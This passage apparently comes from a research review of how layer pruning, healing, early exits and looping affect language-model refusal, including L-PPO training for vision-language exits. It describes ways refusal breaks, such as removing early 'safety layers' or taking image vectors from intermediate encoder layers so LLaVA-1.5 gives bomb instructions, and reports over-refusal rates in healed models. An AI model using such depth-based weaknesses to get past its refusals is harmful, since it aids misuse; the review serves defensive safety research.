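The method of counting may explain much of this. After a four-layer cut, only about 34% of the model's answers to harmful prompts were coherent refusals, and most of the rest were broken text. The phrase search that Dhoka and colleagues used would count such text as compliance, and they did not judge whether the answers gave harmful help. Azizi and colleagues did, and found such help in fewer than 1% of this model's answers at every depth. The cuts also differed in size and perhaps in location, so some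 of the disagreement may be real.

Removing layers made Qwen3-1.7B more compliant. The share of its coherent answers that gave harmful help rose from 8.9% to 14.3% with two layers removed and 27.0% with four. But so few answers were coherent that the number of harmful ones fell, from about 23 in 260 to 13 and then 10. Before healing, a pruned model is often too damaged to help anyone, including someone with bad intentions. Healing makes it fluent again, so the greater danger is healing that restores fluency but not refusal.

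### Which layers carry refusal

Earlier work on larger models suggested that refusal depends mainly on early layers. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Layer-specific Editing*, gave 100 harmful prompts to four models of 7 or 13 billion parameters. For each prompt, they removed longer and longer runs of neighbouring layers, up to half the model, until it gave a harmful answer. They called the layers that appeared most often in these removed runs the safety layers. In all four models, the safety layers clustered near the start, and almost none of the later layers seemed to matter. The most frequent were layers 4 to 6 in Llama-2-7B and 2 to 6 in Mistral-7B, each of which has 32 layers. With the safety layers removed, the models answered harmful requests even without a jailbreak.

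Ordinary layer pruning, which mostly removes middle and late layers, can also weaken refusal. Removing only layers 12 and 13 of 16 from Llama-3.2-1B eliminated 61% of its refusal gap. This is compatible with the importance of early layers if refusal needs them to recognise a harmful request and later layers to turn that recognition into a written refusal. Consistent with this explanation, Zhao and colleagues report that the model's internal vectors for harmful and harmless prompts stay similar up to about layer 10 and separate only after that. They searched for whichever cut broke refusal on each prompt, so their results identify layers whose loss can break refusal but do not show that removing the others is safe.

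Zhao and colleagues also used the safety layers in a defence. They edited the weights of those layers and a few in the middle so that each of the last three layers would produce a refusal when read through the output head. Mistral-7B had complied with 64.8% of plain harmful prompts, and after the edit it complied with none. LoRA, trained on the same examples but only on the final output, reduced the figure to 32.1%. The choice of layer also made a large difference. PAIR, an attack in which a second model keeps rewriting the prompt, succeeded 85.0% of the time against the original model. Editing layer 4 alone cut this to 12.3%, while editing layer 26 alone cut it to 78.4%. The edited model was tested with all its layers in place, so it is not known whether its new refusals would survive if layers were later removed.

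These results suggest that healing only the last few layers is a poor way to restore refusal. Dhoka and colleagues compared retraining only the last three layers with using LoRA in every layer, measuring all six abilities together. The two methods worked about equally well for Llama, but in the other three models, retraining only the last three layers recovered 5 to 18 percentage points less of the original performance on average.

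### What healing restored

Dhoka and colleagues built six sets of healing data, one for each ability except knowledge, plus one of general instructions. Each set began with about 1,300 prompts. The safety set mixed harmful requests from a public collection with ordinary harmless instructions. The unpruned version of each model was the teacher and wrote the answers. The researchers threw out answers that contained invalid JSON, used an unknown function, broke an instruction or got a maths problem wrong. They list no such check for the safety set, so the pruned model presumably learned from the teacher's refusals whether or not they were warranted.

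The standard run used 1 million tokens, split equally, or about 167,000 for each set. It trained LoRA matrices in every layer and took only a few hundred updates. Function calling recovered to 54% of its original score in Qwen and 88–97% in the other models. Maths recovered to only 15–38% of its original score, while refusal recovered to 96–104% in all four models.

Refusal therefore took far less training to restore than maths, perhaps because refusals are short and much the same every time. Even far more training may not restore maths after many layers are removed. Shrestha and colleagues examined a Llama model that had half its layers removed and was then trained on about 94 billion tokens with the original model as its teacher. It still had not regained its reasoning ability, though the method used to produce it differed from theirs in too many ways for a direct comparison.

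Dhoka and colleagues also asked whether a cleverer division of the data would help. They tried giving each set a share in proportion to the damage that pruning had done to its ability. They also built a planner, which ran 21 short trial heals and fitted a curve to each ability:

predicted share of original score = share after pruning + a · (1 − e^(−x/τ)).

Here x is the amount of useful training data, a is the most that healing can add, and τ sets how much data the recovery takes. The planner then chose the mixture with the highest predicted total. The planner's trials used 3.48 million tokens before the real run of 1 million, so the researchers gave an equal-shares run 4.48 million tokens to make the comparison fair.

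The longer run did at least as well as the planner in every family. It raised maths to 58% of the original score in Llama and 29–37% in the others. The planner's trials were too short to show this slow recovery. For Qwen, the fitted curve predicted that healing could recover at most 10 percentage points of the lost maths score, but the longer run recovered 29. However, SmolLM2's function calling got worse with more healing, falling from 93% of its original score to 77%.

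### Copying the teacher's over-refusal

The full-size Qwen model refuses 97% of harmful prompts and 51% of harmless ones. Healing with equal shares reproduced both behaviors. The table gives the approximate percentage of harmful prompts refused, then the percentage of harmless ones. The figures for harmful prompts are calculated from the published refusal scores and may be off by up to three percentage points.

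| Model | Equal shares, 1M tokens | Equal shares, 4.48M tokens | Shares by damage, 1M tokens | Planner, 1M tokens plus trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 89% / 16% | 83% / 14% | 79% / 15% | 65% / 9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 99% / 59% | 98% / 52% | 68% / 9% | 50% / 6% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 75% / 21% | 67% / 23% | 73% / 19% | 76% / 19% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 79% / 16% | 83% / 16% | 75% / 12% | 80% / 15% |

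For Qwen, the planner allocated no tokens to the safety set. The resulting model rarely refused harmless prompts, but it failed to refuse half of the harmful ones. Its refusal score was still (0.50 + 0.94)/2 = 0.72, almost the same as the original model's score of (0.97 + 0.49)/2 = 0.73. The refusal gap also changed little, from 0.46 to 0.44. The planner was maximising a total that included the refusal score, which probably explains why it left out the safety data.

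SmolLM2 had a similar tradeoff. It refused 43% of harmful prompts and 8% of harmless ones under a second version of the planner, which gave no credit for scores above the original model's, compared with 75% and 21% under equal shares. The planner also lowered both rates in Llama, but there it trained only the last three layers, so the data mixture may not be the cause. OLMo hardly changed under any plan.

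Dividing the data according to how much each ability had been damaged gave Qwen a better balance than either extreme. It refused about 68% of harmful prompts and 9% of harmless ones, a wider gap than the original model had. Refusal had suffered less than most abilities on raw scores, so this rule gave the safety set only about 5% of the tokens instead of 17%, by a rough calculation from the damage figures. With only 100 prompts of each kind, the rates are uncertain by about 10 percentage points, and the result needs repeating. Still, it suggests that a small amount of safety data can restore much of a model's refusal without all of its over-refusal.

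The content of the safety set may matter as well as its size. Its harmless half consisted of ordinary instructions, while XSTest's harmless prompts sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. Qwen therefore had little chance to learn the difference between harmful requests and those that only sound harmful. A developer could delete the teacher's mistaken refusals, or add harmless prompts that sound dangerous and pair them with helpful answers, though Azizi and colleagues saw no clear benefit from adding such prompts in a looped model.

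A student model does not have to inherit its teacher's over-refusal. *SafeSteer* (2026) describes a teacher steered into refusing almost everything, including nearly all of 805 harmless instructions from a test called AlpacaEval. The student learned to be safer from this teacher but did not over-refuse on the same test. However, those instructions are mostly everyday requests, so they are easier than XSTest's. The method also trains the student on the student's own answers, whereas Qwen learned from a fixed set of its teacher's answers.

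### Whether healing data must include refusals

The Qwen run without safety data comes closest to testing this question, but it isn't a clean test because the planner also changed the shares of the other datasets. A direct test would remove only the safety dataset and leave the rest of the recipe unchanged.

Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusal in models that keep all their layers. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that fine-tuning Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B on maths problems, sentiment labels or code raised their attack success rates. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports similar damage when safety-trained student models learned from a teacher's answers to harmless instructions. The damage was worse when the training text used the chat format, which marks the user's and the model's turns. Many healing runs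 also train on a teacher's answers in chat format. A model healed only on harmless data may therefore lose some of its ability to refuse harmful requests when layers are removed, and more during healing.

Developers should probably include refusals in healing data, then, and the amount can be small. Dividing a million tokens of healing data according to damage gave safety roughly 5% to 6% of the tokens, and the four healed models then refused 68% to 79% of harmful prompts. The prompts were all plain requests, so these figures do not show how the models would respond to a jailbreak.

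### Pruned models in production

Companies prune larger models and retrain them for far longer, but they don't always report what happens to refusal. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) describes how NVIDIA took a 12-billion-parameter model that already had instruction and safety training, cut it from 62 layers to 56, and narrowed the remaining layers. NVIDIA then used distillation, training the smaller model to match the original's probabilities for every possible next token. It chose a mixture of 70% post-training data and 30% pretraining text because that gave the best maths accuracy. The post-training collection held some 11.5 million examples, of which 2,000 were safety examples. Later stages trained the pruned model on preferences and rewards, and NVIDIA tracked their effect with tests of function calling, instruction following, knowledge and chat quality, none of which measure refusal.

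Kinas, Ociepa and colleagues (2026), in *Bielik-Minitron-7B*, did most of their safety training after removing layers. They reduced an 11-billion-parameter Polish model from 50 layers to 40, narrowed its feed-forward parts, and distilled it on ordinary text. They then gave the smaller model a full course of post-training, with about 20 million instruction examples, 114,000 preference examples and 143,000 reinforcement-learning tasks. The clear advantage of this order is that the safety training acts on the network people will run. Kinas and colleagues credit the preference stage with making harmful answers much less likely. The model kept about 90% of the original's performance overall on the nine benchmarks in their summary of results, but the summary includes no refusal test. Such a test can be small, as the one that revealed Qwen's over-refusal used 200 prompts.

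## Safety training for early exits from an image encoder

Unlike healing, which repairs a network after layers have been permanently removed, early exit keeps the layers in place and lets an operator move the stopping point after release. In *Layer-wise Alignment*, Bachu, Shayegani and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Riverside, trained models to refuse harmful requests at such stopping points, and they say their method adds no filters. The models take both pictures and text. The exits shorten only the image encoder, so the language model that writes the answer keeps all its layers.

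### A harmless picture with a harmful question

A vision-language model joins three networks. The image encoder cuts a picture into small squares, turns each square into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of transformer layers. A much smaller network, the projector, converts the results to the vector length that the language model uses. The language model then processes these vectors together with the user's question and writes an answer. The study's main subject is LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023. Its encoder has 24 layers and its language model, Vicuna-7B, has 32.

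The projector normally takes its input from the encoder's last or second-to-last layer. This is mostly a convention, according to Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Language Models See Better When They Look Shallower*. Every encoder layer puts out vectors of the same length, so the projector will accept any of them. An exit after layer l gives

e(l) = encoder output after layer l,
answer = language model(projector(e(l)), question).

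Bachu and colleagues first described how early exits affect refusal in *Unfair Alignment* (2024), an earlier version of the study. They took ten harmful requests from AdvBench, a public list, and added a harmless ending such as "in this city?" to connect each one to a picture. They paired each request with each of ten ordinary pictures, including a city skyline and a television, to make 100 pairs. None of the requests used a jailbreak. With the default encoder layer, LLaVA-1.5 refused to explain how to make a bomb. When the researchers took the vectors for the same picture from layer 9 or layer 15, the model began to give instructions.

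The table shows the attack success rates in that first version, with Llama Guard as the judge. "Early", "middle" and "late" mean exits 1–8, 9–16 and 17–24 for LLaVA-1.5, and exits 1–10, 11–20 and 21–32 for Llama 3.2, an 11-billion-parameter model from Meta.

| Exits | LLaVA-1.5, average | LLaVA-1.5, worst exit | Llama 3.2, average | Llama 3.2, worst exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 50.0% | 57% | 13.7% | 58% |
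| Middle | 46.6% | 59% | 0.4% | 2% |
| Late | 21.4% | 33% | 1.3% | 4% |

Llama 3.2 was much safer at exits from layer 11 onward. The average for its ten earlier exits masks at least one very weak exit, since the worst accounts for more than two-fifths of the group's total. The 2025 version added a third model, LLaVA-NeXT, and found the same weakness.

An operator might use an intermediate encoder layer for speed or for accuracy. Samsung Research's *T-GEMS* adds exits to CLIP, the family of encoders that LLaVA-1.5 uses, so that easy pictures need less computation. In a whole vision-language model, though, this would reduce computation only slightly. LLaVA-1.5's encoder has about 0.3 billion parameters and its language model has about 7 billion, so dropping half the encoder's layers would remove only about 2% of the total. Other designers take features from intermediate layers, or combine several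 layers, because this works better for a particular task. This weakness is probably more likely to appear in a real product through those designs than through attempts to increase speed.

### Why the picture's layer affects refusal

The image encoder never receives the question, so it can't contain a check for harmful requests that skipping its last layers would delete. The language model does all the refusing. In these tests, its weights and the words of the request stayed the same, and only the vectors for an irrelevant picture changed.

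Bachu and colleagues explain the effect as a failure to generalise. Safety training taught the vision-language model to refuse harmful words in contexts that included image vectors from the default layer. Vectors from layer 9 lie in a different region, so combining them with a harmful question creates an input unlike any in the safety training, and the model does not reliably refuse it.

The contrast between the two models fits this account. Llama 3.2's safety training included pictures, whereas LLaVA-1.5 inherited its safety training from a text-only language model. Bachu and colleagues offer this as one possible reason for the difference. If they are right, training with pictures protected Llama 3.2 at exits whose vectors resemble the default ones but left the first few layers exposed. However, the two models differ in many other ways. A more direct test would give the language model equally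 unfamiliar picture vectors from another source, such as added noise, and check whether refusal falls as much.

Unfamiliar input can also degrade the answer. Exits from the first layers sometimes produced incomplete or incoherent text. An exit is therefore most dangerous when its vectors are unfamiliar enough to disrupt refusal but the language model can still write coherently.

### How L-PPO trains one exit

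The remedy is layer-wise clipped proximal policy optimization (L-PPO), which is ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback with one substitution. Training updates only rank-8 LoRA matrices in the language model and leaves the encoder and projector unchanged.

A training step begins with a picture and a question. The encoder runs as far as layer l, the projector converts e(l), and the language model writes an answer one token at a time. The state s(t) before each token consists of the converted picture vectors, the question, and the answer so far. The language model writes token y(t) with probability π(y(t) | s(t)).

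A reward model then scores the finished answer. Optimising that score alone could push the language model into odd text that happens to score well, so the reward includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. In its usual form the reward for each token is

r(t) = −β · log[ π(y(t) | s(t)) / π_ref(y(t) | s(t)) ],

where π_ref is the model before training, and the last token also receives the reward model's score. Averaged over answers, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Bachu and colleagues start β at 0.2 and adjust it during training. At that value, a token that has become twice as likely as it was originally costs 0.2 · log 2, or about 0.14.

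Most of the reward arrives only at the end of the answer, so the algorithm has to work out which tokens earned it. A value function V(s), trained alongside the policy, predicts the reward still to come from a given state. The surprise at each token is

δ(t) = r(t) + γ · V(s(t+1)) − V(s(t)),

where γ is a discount on later rewards. Suppose the prediction is 0.2 before the model writes "sorry" and 0.9 afterward. With no reward at that token itself and γ at 1, the surprise is 0.7, and the word gets credit for it. The advantage A(t) adds up this surprise and the later ones, with shrinking weights:

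A(t) = δ(t) + γλ · δ(t+1) + (γλ)² · δ(t+2) + …

When λ is 0, the advantage depends only on the next prediction, so it is steady but includes any error in V. Raising λ to 1 removes that error by using everything that actually followed, but makes the estimate noisy.

Next comes the update. The algorithm reuses each small batch of answers for 20 to 30 rounds, and in the meantime the model drifts away from the version that wrote them. The ratio

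K(t) = π_new(y(t) | s(t)) / π_old(y(t) | s(t))

tracks this drift. It starts at 1, and it reaches 1.5 if a token's probability has risen from 0.2 to 0.3. The loss for the token is

loss = −min( K · A, clip(K, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ),

where clip forces K into the range between its two limits. Take K = 1.5, ε = 0.2 and an advantage of +1. The first product is 1.5, and the second is 1.2, because the clip cuts K to 1.2. The smaller is 1.2, so the loss is −1.2. Raising the token's probability any further leaves the loss at −1.2, and the token stops influencing the update. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), which introduced the method, this is the purpose of the clip: it removes the incentive to move the ratio outside the range.

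At this ratio, the clip takes effect only when the advantage is positive. If the advantage had been −1, the two products would have been −1.5 and −1.2. The smaller is −1.5, so the loss would have been 1.5 and the token would have kept its full influence. Training therefore still lowers the probability of a bad token that has become more likely.

L-PPO adapts this method to early exits by making one change. It uses e(l) instead of the default layer's output wherever the language model computes a probability. The model therefore trains on the kind of input it will get from that exit, and the loss is based on its responses to that input.

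### What the improvement guarantee covers

Bachu and colleagues state that L-PPO ensures monotonic improvement, meaning that performance never falls from one update to the next. They define the weakness at an exit as expected regret, which is the gap in expected reward between the best possible policy and the current one. They conclude that training shrinks this gap.

The guarantee comes from *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), the forerunner of PPO. Let J(π) be the expected reward of a policy π, and let S(π) be an estimate of it computed from the states that the old policy visits. The theorem is

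J(new) ≥ S(new) − C · D_max(old, new),

where C is a constant and D_max is the largest KL divergence between the two policies in any state. When the new policy equals the old one, the divergence is zero and both sides equal J(old). An update that maximises the right-hand side can't leave it below that starting value. J(new) is at least as large as the right-hand side, so it can't be below J(old) either.

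The argument is sound for an algorithm that knows the exact advantages and limits D_max in every state. But L-PPO estimates advantages with a learned value function and clips ratios instead of limiting D_max. Even the 2015 paper describes its practical algorithm as an approximation to the one with the guarantee.

Clipping is a loose substitute for measuring the true distance between policies, because it checks only the token the model sampled. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this check as a noisy, single-sample estimate of that distance. Suppose a token's probability falls from 0.90 to 0.75. The ratio is 0.83, which is within the permitted range, even though 15% of the probability has moved to other tokens. If a token's probability instead rises from 0.0001 to 0.001, the ratio is 10, which is far outside the range, even though less than 0.1% of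 the probability has moved.

The length of the answer causes more trouble. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, work out how far the estimate S can be from the truth. In its classical form the limit is

error ≤ T · (T − 1) · δ_max,

where T is the number of tokens, δ_max is the largest divergence at any token, and rewards run from 0 to 1. With T at 4,096 and δ_max at only 0.0001, the limit is about 1,677, which rules nothing out. They consider the classical bound acceptable for tasks of about 100 steps, but at the same divergence it is still 0.99, almost the whole range of the reward. They derive tighter limits, and these too depend on the largest divergence at any token, which clipping cannot control.

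PPO often works well in practice without a proof, and L-PPO may too. Even if the guarantee held exactly, it would apply only to J, the expected reward at exit l, as scored by the reward model on prompts like those in training. It would not cover other exits, different kinds of prompts, or errors in the reward model's scores.

The theorem does not cover other exits. Exits at layers 9 and 15 put the language model in different states, each with its own expected reward, so an update that raises the reward at layer 15 could lower it at layer 9 or at the default layer without violating the theorem. The theorem also does not cover the reward model's accuracy. If the reward model gives garbled replies high scores, producing more of them counts as improvement, and the "best possible policy" in the definition of regret is only the best by those same scores. Finally, the guarantee that performance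 won't fall does not set a minimum level, so a drop in attack success from 65% to 64% would satisfy it.

### Results on LLaVA-1.5

The training prompts came from RedTeam2K, a collection of harmful questions covering 16 kinds of forbidden content. Bachu and colleagues tested the retrained LLaVA-1.5 on held-out RedTeam2K prompts, on their custom pairs, and on AdvBench requests paired with everyday photographs from COCO, a public collection. The figures are attack success rates averaged over the encoder's exits, with Llama Guard judging whether each attack succeeded.

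| Test prompts | Before L-PPO | After L-PPO | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedTeam2K, held out | 50.6% | 10.5% | 79% |
| Custom pairs | 64.6% | 38.0% | 41% |
| AdvBench with COCO photographs | 62.7% | 42.4% | 32% |

The improvement was about twice as large on prompts from the training source as on the other two tests. Even those tests were not very different from the training source, because RedTeam2K draws some of its prompts from AdvBench. The improvement might be smaller still on quite different kinds of requests.

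Supervised fine-tuning on RedTeam2K did worse than L-PPO. On the custom pairs, it reduced average attack success from 64.6% to 55.1%. Most of that reduction came from the early exits, where the rate fell from 75.4% to 51.2%. The rate fell only from 70.0% to 69.0% at the middle exits and from 48.5% to 45.2% at the late exits, whereas L-PPO reduced these rates to 47.5% and 21.3%, respectively.

Bachu and colleagues suspect that supervised fine-tuning overfits because its loss works token by token. They also observe that a fine-tuned model tends to continue a harmful answer once it has started one. Qi and colleagues found the same tendency in text models, and reinforcement learning may counter it by penalising the harmful start itself. But this is one comparison on one model, and Dhoka and colleagues restored most of the lost refusal in pruned text models with supervised fine-tuning alone. It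 is therefore too early to conclude that shortened models need reinforcement learning.

The retrained model stayed about as useful as before. On VQA-v2, a test of questions about photographs, its average accuracy across the exits was 48.7% before training and 48.2% after. To measure over-refusal, the researchers paired 150 harmless XSTest prompts with COCO photographs and searched the answers for refusal phrases. The average refusal rate fell from 0.047 to 0.040, or from about seven prompts in 150 to six. It fell most at the early exits, from 0.084 to 0.065, and rose slightly at the late exits, from 0.029 to 0.032. These differences are too small to show that L-PPO makes the model less prone to over-refusal, as Bachu and colleagues suggest it can, but the low refusal rates make it unlikely that the model became safer by refusing everything.

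### Human raters and the automatic judge

How much L-PPO appears to help, and which exits appear weakest, depends on who judges the answers. Three volunteers each rated 200 answers without knowing which exit had produced them or whether the model had been trained with L-PPO. They gave 1 for harmful, 0 for harmless and 0.5 if unsure. The next table compares their ratings on the custom pairs with Llama Guard's, and adds the average score from a reward model, for which higher is better.

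| Exits | Llama Guard, before → after | Human raters, before → after | Reward score, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early (1–8) | 75.4% → 45.2% | 29.5% → 17.5% | 0.57 → 0.62 |
| Middle (9–16) | 70.0% → 47.5% | 55.1% → 20.0% | −0.34 → 0.46 |
| Late (17–24) | 48.5% → 21.3% | 66.0% → 12.7% | −0.52 → 0.90 |
| Average | 64.6% → 38.0% | 50.2% → 16.7% | −0.09 → 0.66 |

Before training, Llama Guard rated the early exits as the most harmful and the late exits as the least. The human ratings and the reward scores both gave the opposite order, with the highest rewards for the early exits. The claim that safety is weakest in the encoder's early layers therefore depends heavily on one automatic judge, at least for LLaVA-1.5.

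The sample of human-rated answers is small. If the 200 answers were spread evenly over two test sets, three groups of exits and the two versions of the model, each figure comes from about 17 answers and has a margin of error of around 20 percentage points. The difference at the late exits (66.0% against 48.5%) is therefore uncertain, but the 46-point gap at the early exits is too large to be explained by the small sample. The three raters agreed closely, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.89 (a measure of agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect).

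Broken text is the most likely cause of the early gap. Early exits produce more of it than later ones, and Llama Guard can misclassify it. Bachu and colleagues saw it label a single Cyrillic letter as unsafe. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a wider audit, compares four automatic judges, including Llama Guard 3, with 6,642 human labels on answers that models gave under attack. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. Many attacks seemed more successful than they were because a judge flagged answers that people considered harmless, and the audit lists distorted output as one reason for such errors. The audit covered only answers that another automatic judge had already marked as harmful. These are harder to judge than ordinary refusals, but the broken text from early exits is similarly hard.

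The study's two versions also suggest that the choice of judge matters a lot. Before any safety training for exits, LLaVA-1.5's average attack success on the custom pairs was about 39% in the 2024 version and 64.6% in the 2025 version. The toxicity scores, which come from a separate tool called Perspective API, are the same in both versions to within rounding: 8.2, 12.9 and 11.0 for the early, middle and late exits. Most probably the answers were the same and the judge had changed, perhaps to another release of Llama Guard. Comparing the 2024 figure before training (39%) with the 2025 figure after it (38.0%) would therefore wrongly suggest that L-PPO had almost no effect.

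Toxicity scores are also flawed, because Perspective API raises the score for offensive words wherever they occur. It gave a toxicity score of 42 to a polite refusal that repeated the words of the request, and 1.7 to "I'm sorry" alone. A model can therefore lower its toxicity score by refusing more vaguely, so the fall in average toxicity from 10.7 to 6.2 is weak evidence of safer behaviour.

L-PPO appears more effective when people rate the responses than when Llama Guard does. On the custom pairs, attack success fell by two-thirds in the human ratings, from 50.2% to 16.7%, but by only about two-fifths in Llama Guard's. On AdvBench with COCO photographs, the human average fell from 62.5% to about 17.8%, while Llama Guard's figure fell from 62.7% to 42.4%. Llama Guard probably overstates the harm that remains after training, as well as the harm at the early exits before training.

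The raters also saw far more improvement at the late exits (a drop of 53 percentage points) than at the early ones (a drop of 12). Reward scores likewise rose by 1.42 at the late exits and by 0.05 at the early ones. Bachu and colleagues attribute the weak results at the early exits to the reward model, which learned from people's preferences between well-formed answers. People have no clear preference between two nonsensical answers, and it is unclear how such answers should be scored. If a garbled reply scores nearly as well as a refusal, training does little to steer the model toward refusing.

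### Answers that did not become refusals

Bachu and colleagues sort the effects of training into three kinds and give an example of each. At exit 22, the model gave advice on harassing women before training and properly refused afterward. At exit 15, it initially gave detailed help in response to a request for a website about making a gun. After training, it gave no details but affirmed that making a gun was possible and did not refuse. At exit 17, it answered a request concerning drug equipment with a list of steps both before and after training.

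The model's answer to one bomb request at exit 15 is hard to classify. After L-PPO, it replied, "I'm sorry, I'm not sure what you're asking." This is safe, and Bachu and colleagues count it as an appropriate refusal, but it doesn't show that the model recognised the request as dangerous. The model may equally have learned to write this when the picture vectors are confusing and the question has a certain tone. The low over-refusal rate is some evidence against that, since XSTest's harmless prompts also sound dangerous.

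Some of the fall in attack success from 64.6% to 38.0% therefore consists of evasions, vague remarks and broken text.

### One exit at a time

Each L-PPO training run prepares the model for a single exit. Covering all 24 exits of LLaVA-1.5's encoder takes 24 runs, each of which produces its own set of LoRA matrices. The tables average results over exits that were trained for separately, so they don't show that any one model is safe at every exit.

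That limits what a developer can release. A model with one set merged into its weights refuses by default only at the exit that set was trained for, so an operator who moves the exit from layer 15 to layer 9 needs a different set. The method therefore covers only a single known exit.

Bachu and colleagues call training for all layers together a natural next step and leave it to future research. They expect drawbacks because the encoder's layers represent pictures differently, and forcing one set of weights to handle them all might weaken safety at each exit and reduce usefulness. Researchers have since trained text models at many depths at once.

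### The university's account

The university's news release, *UCR researchers fortify AI against rogue rewiring* (Bernstein, 2025), overstates the result when it says the retrained model "reliably refused to answer dangerous queries", even with only a fraction of its original architecture. The retrained LLaVA-1.5 refused much more often than before, but it still gave harmful answers to between 10.5% and 42.4% of harmful requests, depending on the test, as measured by Llama Guard. On the custom pairs, human raters put the rate at 16.7%.

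The phrase about a fraction of the architecture also needs qualifying, because all 32 layers of the language model, which hold most of the parameters, ran in every test. The release introduces the work with models that companies strip down for phones and cars, where they usually cut the language model. L-PPO might help there too, since the algorithm doesn't require the early exit to be in an image encoder, but these experiments don't show that it does. A language model that stops at layer 16 loses part of the network that produces refusals, whereas LLaVA-1.5 lost only some processing of an image unrelated to the question.

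Bernstein quotes the senior author, Amit Roy-Chowdhury, as saying that some skipped layers are essential for preventing unsafe output. This is only indirectly true of the image encoder, because its last layers produce the kind of input on which the language model learned to refuse. In the same release, Bachu describes a model that behaves well "by default, even when it's been modified". The experiments support this for a modification that the developer chose in advance and trained for. The release presents safety across every internal layer as a goal not yet reached, and Roy-Chowdhury says that more work remains.

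No other group appears to have repeated the experiment or applied L-PPO to a newer vision-language model. The closest later work, *Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models* (2026), identifies the layers that seem most responsible for safety in LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2.5-VL, then alters the activations there. Interventions in the middle layers left the lowest attack success rates, 21.7% for LLaVA-OneVision and 11.5% for Qwen2.5-VL, compared with 26.8% and 12.1% for early layers and 23.8% and 13.8% for late layers. These differences are modest and come from patching activations, so they do not show whether these newer models would still refuse if their image encoders stopped early. Llama 3.2's strong results from layer 11 onward give some reason to expect that models with more safety training on images are less vulnerable, but its worst early exit still had an attack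 success rate of 58%.

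## Safety training at randomly chosen depths

L-PPO prepares a model for one exit at a time. Azizi and colleagues at the University of Southern California instead trained looped models for every depth in a single run, picking a loop at random for each training example. The trained models gave real help with at most 4% of plain harmful requests at every depth tested. But one of them also refused more than half of the harmless requests when it ran a single loop.

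### Models that repeat their layers

In a looped model, each pass through the shared block f updates the running vector:

h(k+1) = f(h(k), x),

where x is the input and h(k) is the vector after k loops. With two loops instead of four, the output head simply reads h(2) instead of h(4).

In Ouro, f is the whole stack of layers, 24 in the 1.4-billion-parameter model and 48 in the 2.6-billion-parameter one. Each size comes in a base version and a "Thinking" version with extra training in reasoning. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, describe how they trained the head to read the vector after any loop. A small component called the exit gate gives a probability p(t) of stopping after loop t, and the training loss for each token is

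loss = Σ p(t) · loss(t) − β · H(p),

where loss(t) is the next-token loss after loop t. H is the entropy of the stopping probabilities, which is largest when they are equal. This term keeps the gate from putting all its weight on the last loop. Every loop therefore gets practice at writing text, which is why Ouro can still write fluently with half its loops. Refusal got no such attention. The 8.3 million fine-tuning examples for the Thinking versions cover maths, code, science and chat, with no separate safety set.

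Huginn-0125, a 3.5-billion-parameter model introduced in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025), has two entry layers, a block of four layers that repeats, and two exit layers. With 32 loops, a token passes through 2 + 4 · 32 + 2 = 132 layers. The block starts from a random vector and receives the entry layers' output on every loop. Geiping and colleagues drew the number of loops at random during pretraining so that the model would work at many depths. Random-depth safety training applies the same idea to refusals.

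### Earlier evidence that depth affects refusal

Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) had already seen signs of this weakness in an ordinary transformer, the 40-layer Llama 2 13B chat model. In *Who's asking?*, they tested it on 100 requests, most of them harmful, that another model had reworded to look less suspicious. They took the first token of each answer from an intermediate layer instead of the final layer, then counted how often the model started to answer or showed willingness to do so.

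Layer 25 had the highest response rate of any single layer, at 40%, hardly more than the ordinary model's 39%. But different requests got responses at different layers, and 55% got a response from at least one layer after layer 13. Ghandeharioun and colleagues conclude that the safeguards are specific to particular layers. Some of the increase may come from giving the model many chances to answer. The experiment therefore shows that the choice of layer affects which requests a model refuses, but not that any one early exit is much less safe.

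Zhu and colleagues then measured Ouro's harmfulness at one to eight loops on 330 harmful requests. Both model sizes became safer as the number of loops rose, even beyond the four loops used for most of their training. Azizi and colleagues overlook this result when they write that no earlier work had measured safety against loop count. They add a comparison between the loss of refusal and the loss of other abilities, and they test ways to restore refusal.

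### Scoring text from a shallow model

The tests used 260 harmful and 200 harmless prompts. Azizi and colleagues remove repetitive answers with a text-quality filter that needs no judge. It discards an answer if more than 25% of its three-word sequences have already appeared in it, or if more than 2% of its neighbouring word pairs are the same word twice. For example, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking at one loop answered a question about plagiarism detectors with phrases such as "the use of bypassing bypasses" and then repeated ".com" over and over. The judge marked this as harmful compliance, meaning real help with a harmful request, but the filter removed it. At full depth, the filter keeps 92% to 100% of answers.

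The filter changes which prompts count. It kept 99% of Ouro-1.4B-Thinking's answers to harmful prompts at two loops but only 38% at one loop, so the model's one-loop safety figures are uncertain.

Fewer loops also change the length of answers, which could distort the results in other ways. The researchers therefore measured refusal by four methods with different weaknesses:

| Method | What it measures | Problem it avoids | Remaining weakness |
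|---|---|---|---|
| Plain generation | The answer as written, up to a fixed length | None (closest to normal use) | The model may still be reasoning when it runs out of tokens |
| Forced answer | The answer after a capped period of reasoning | Unfinished answers | Cutting off the reasoning may change the decision |
| Equal length | Each prompt's answers, cut to the shortest one at any depth | Differences in length | The cut may come before the harmful part |
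| Scoring without generating | Whether a complying sentence is more probable than a refusal | Length, broken text and judge errors | The model might never write either sentence |

At two or more loops, the first three methods gave refusal gaps within 0.035 of each other. At one loop, the gaps differed by up to 0.156, but all three fell sharply.

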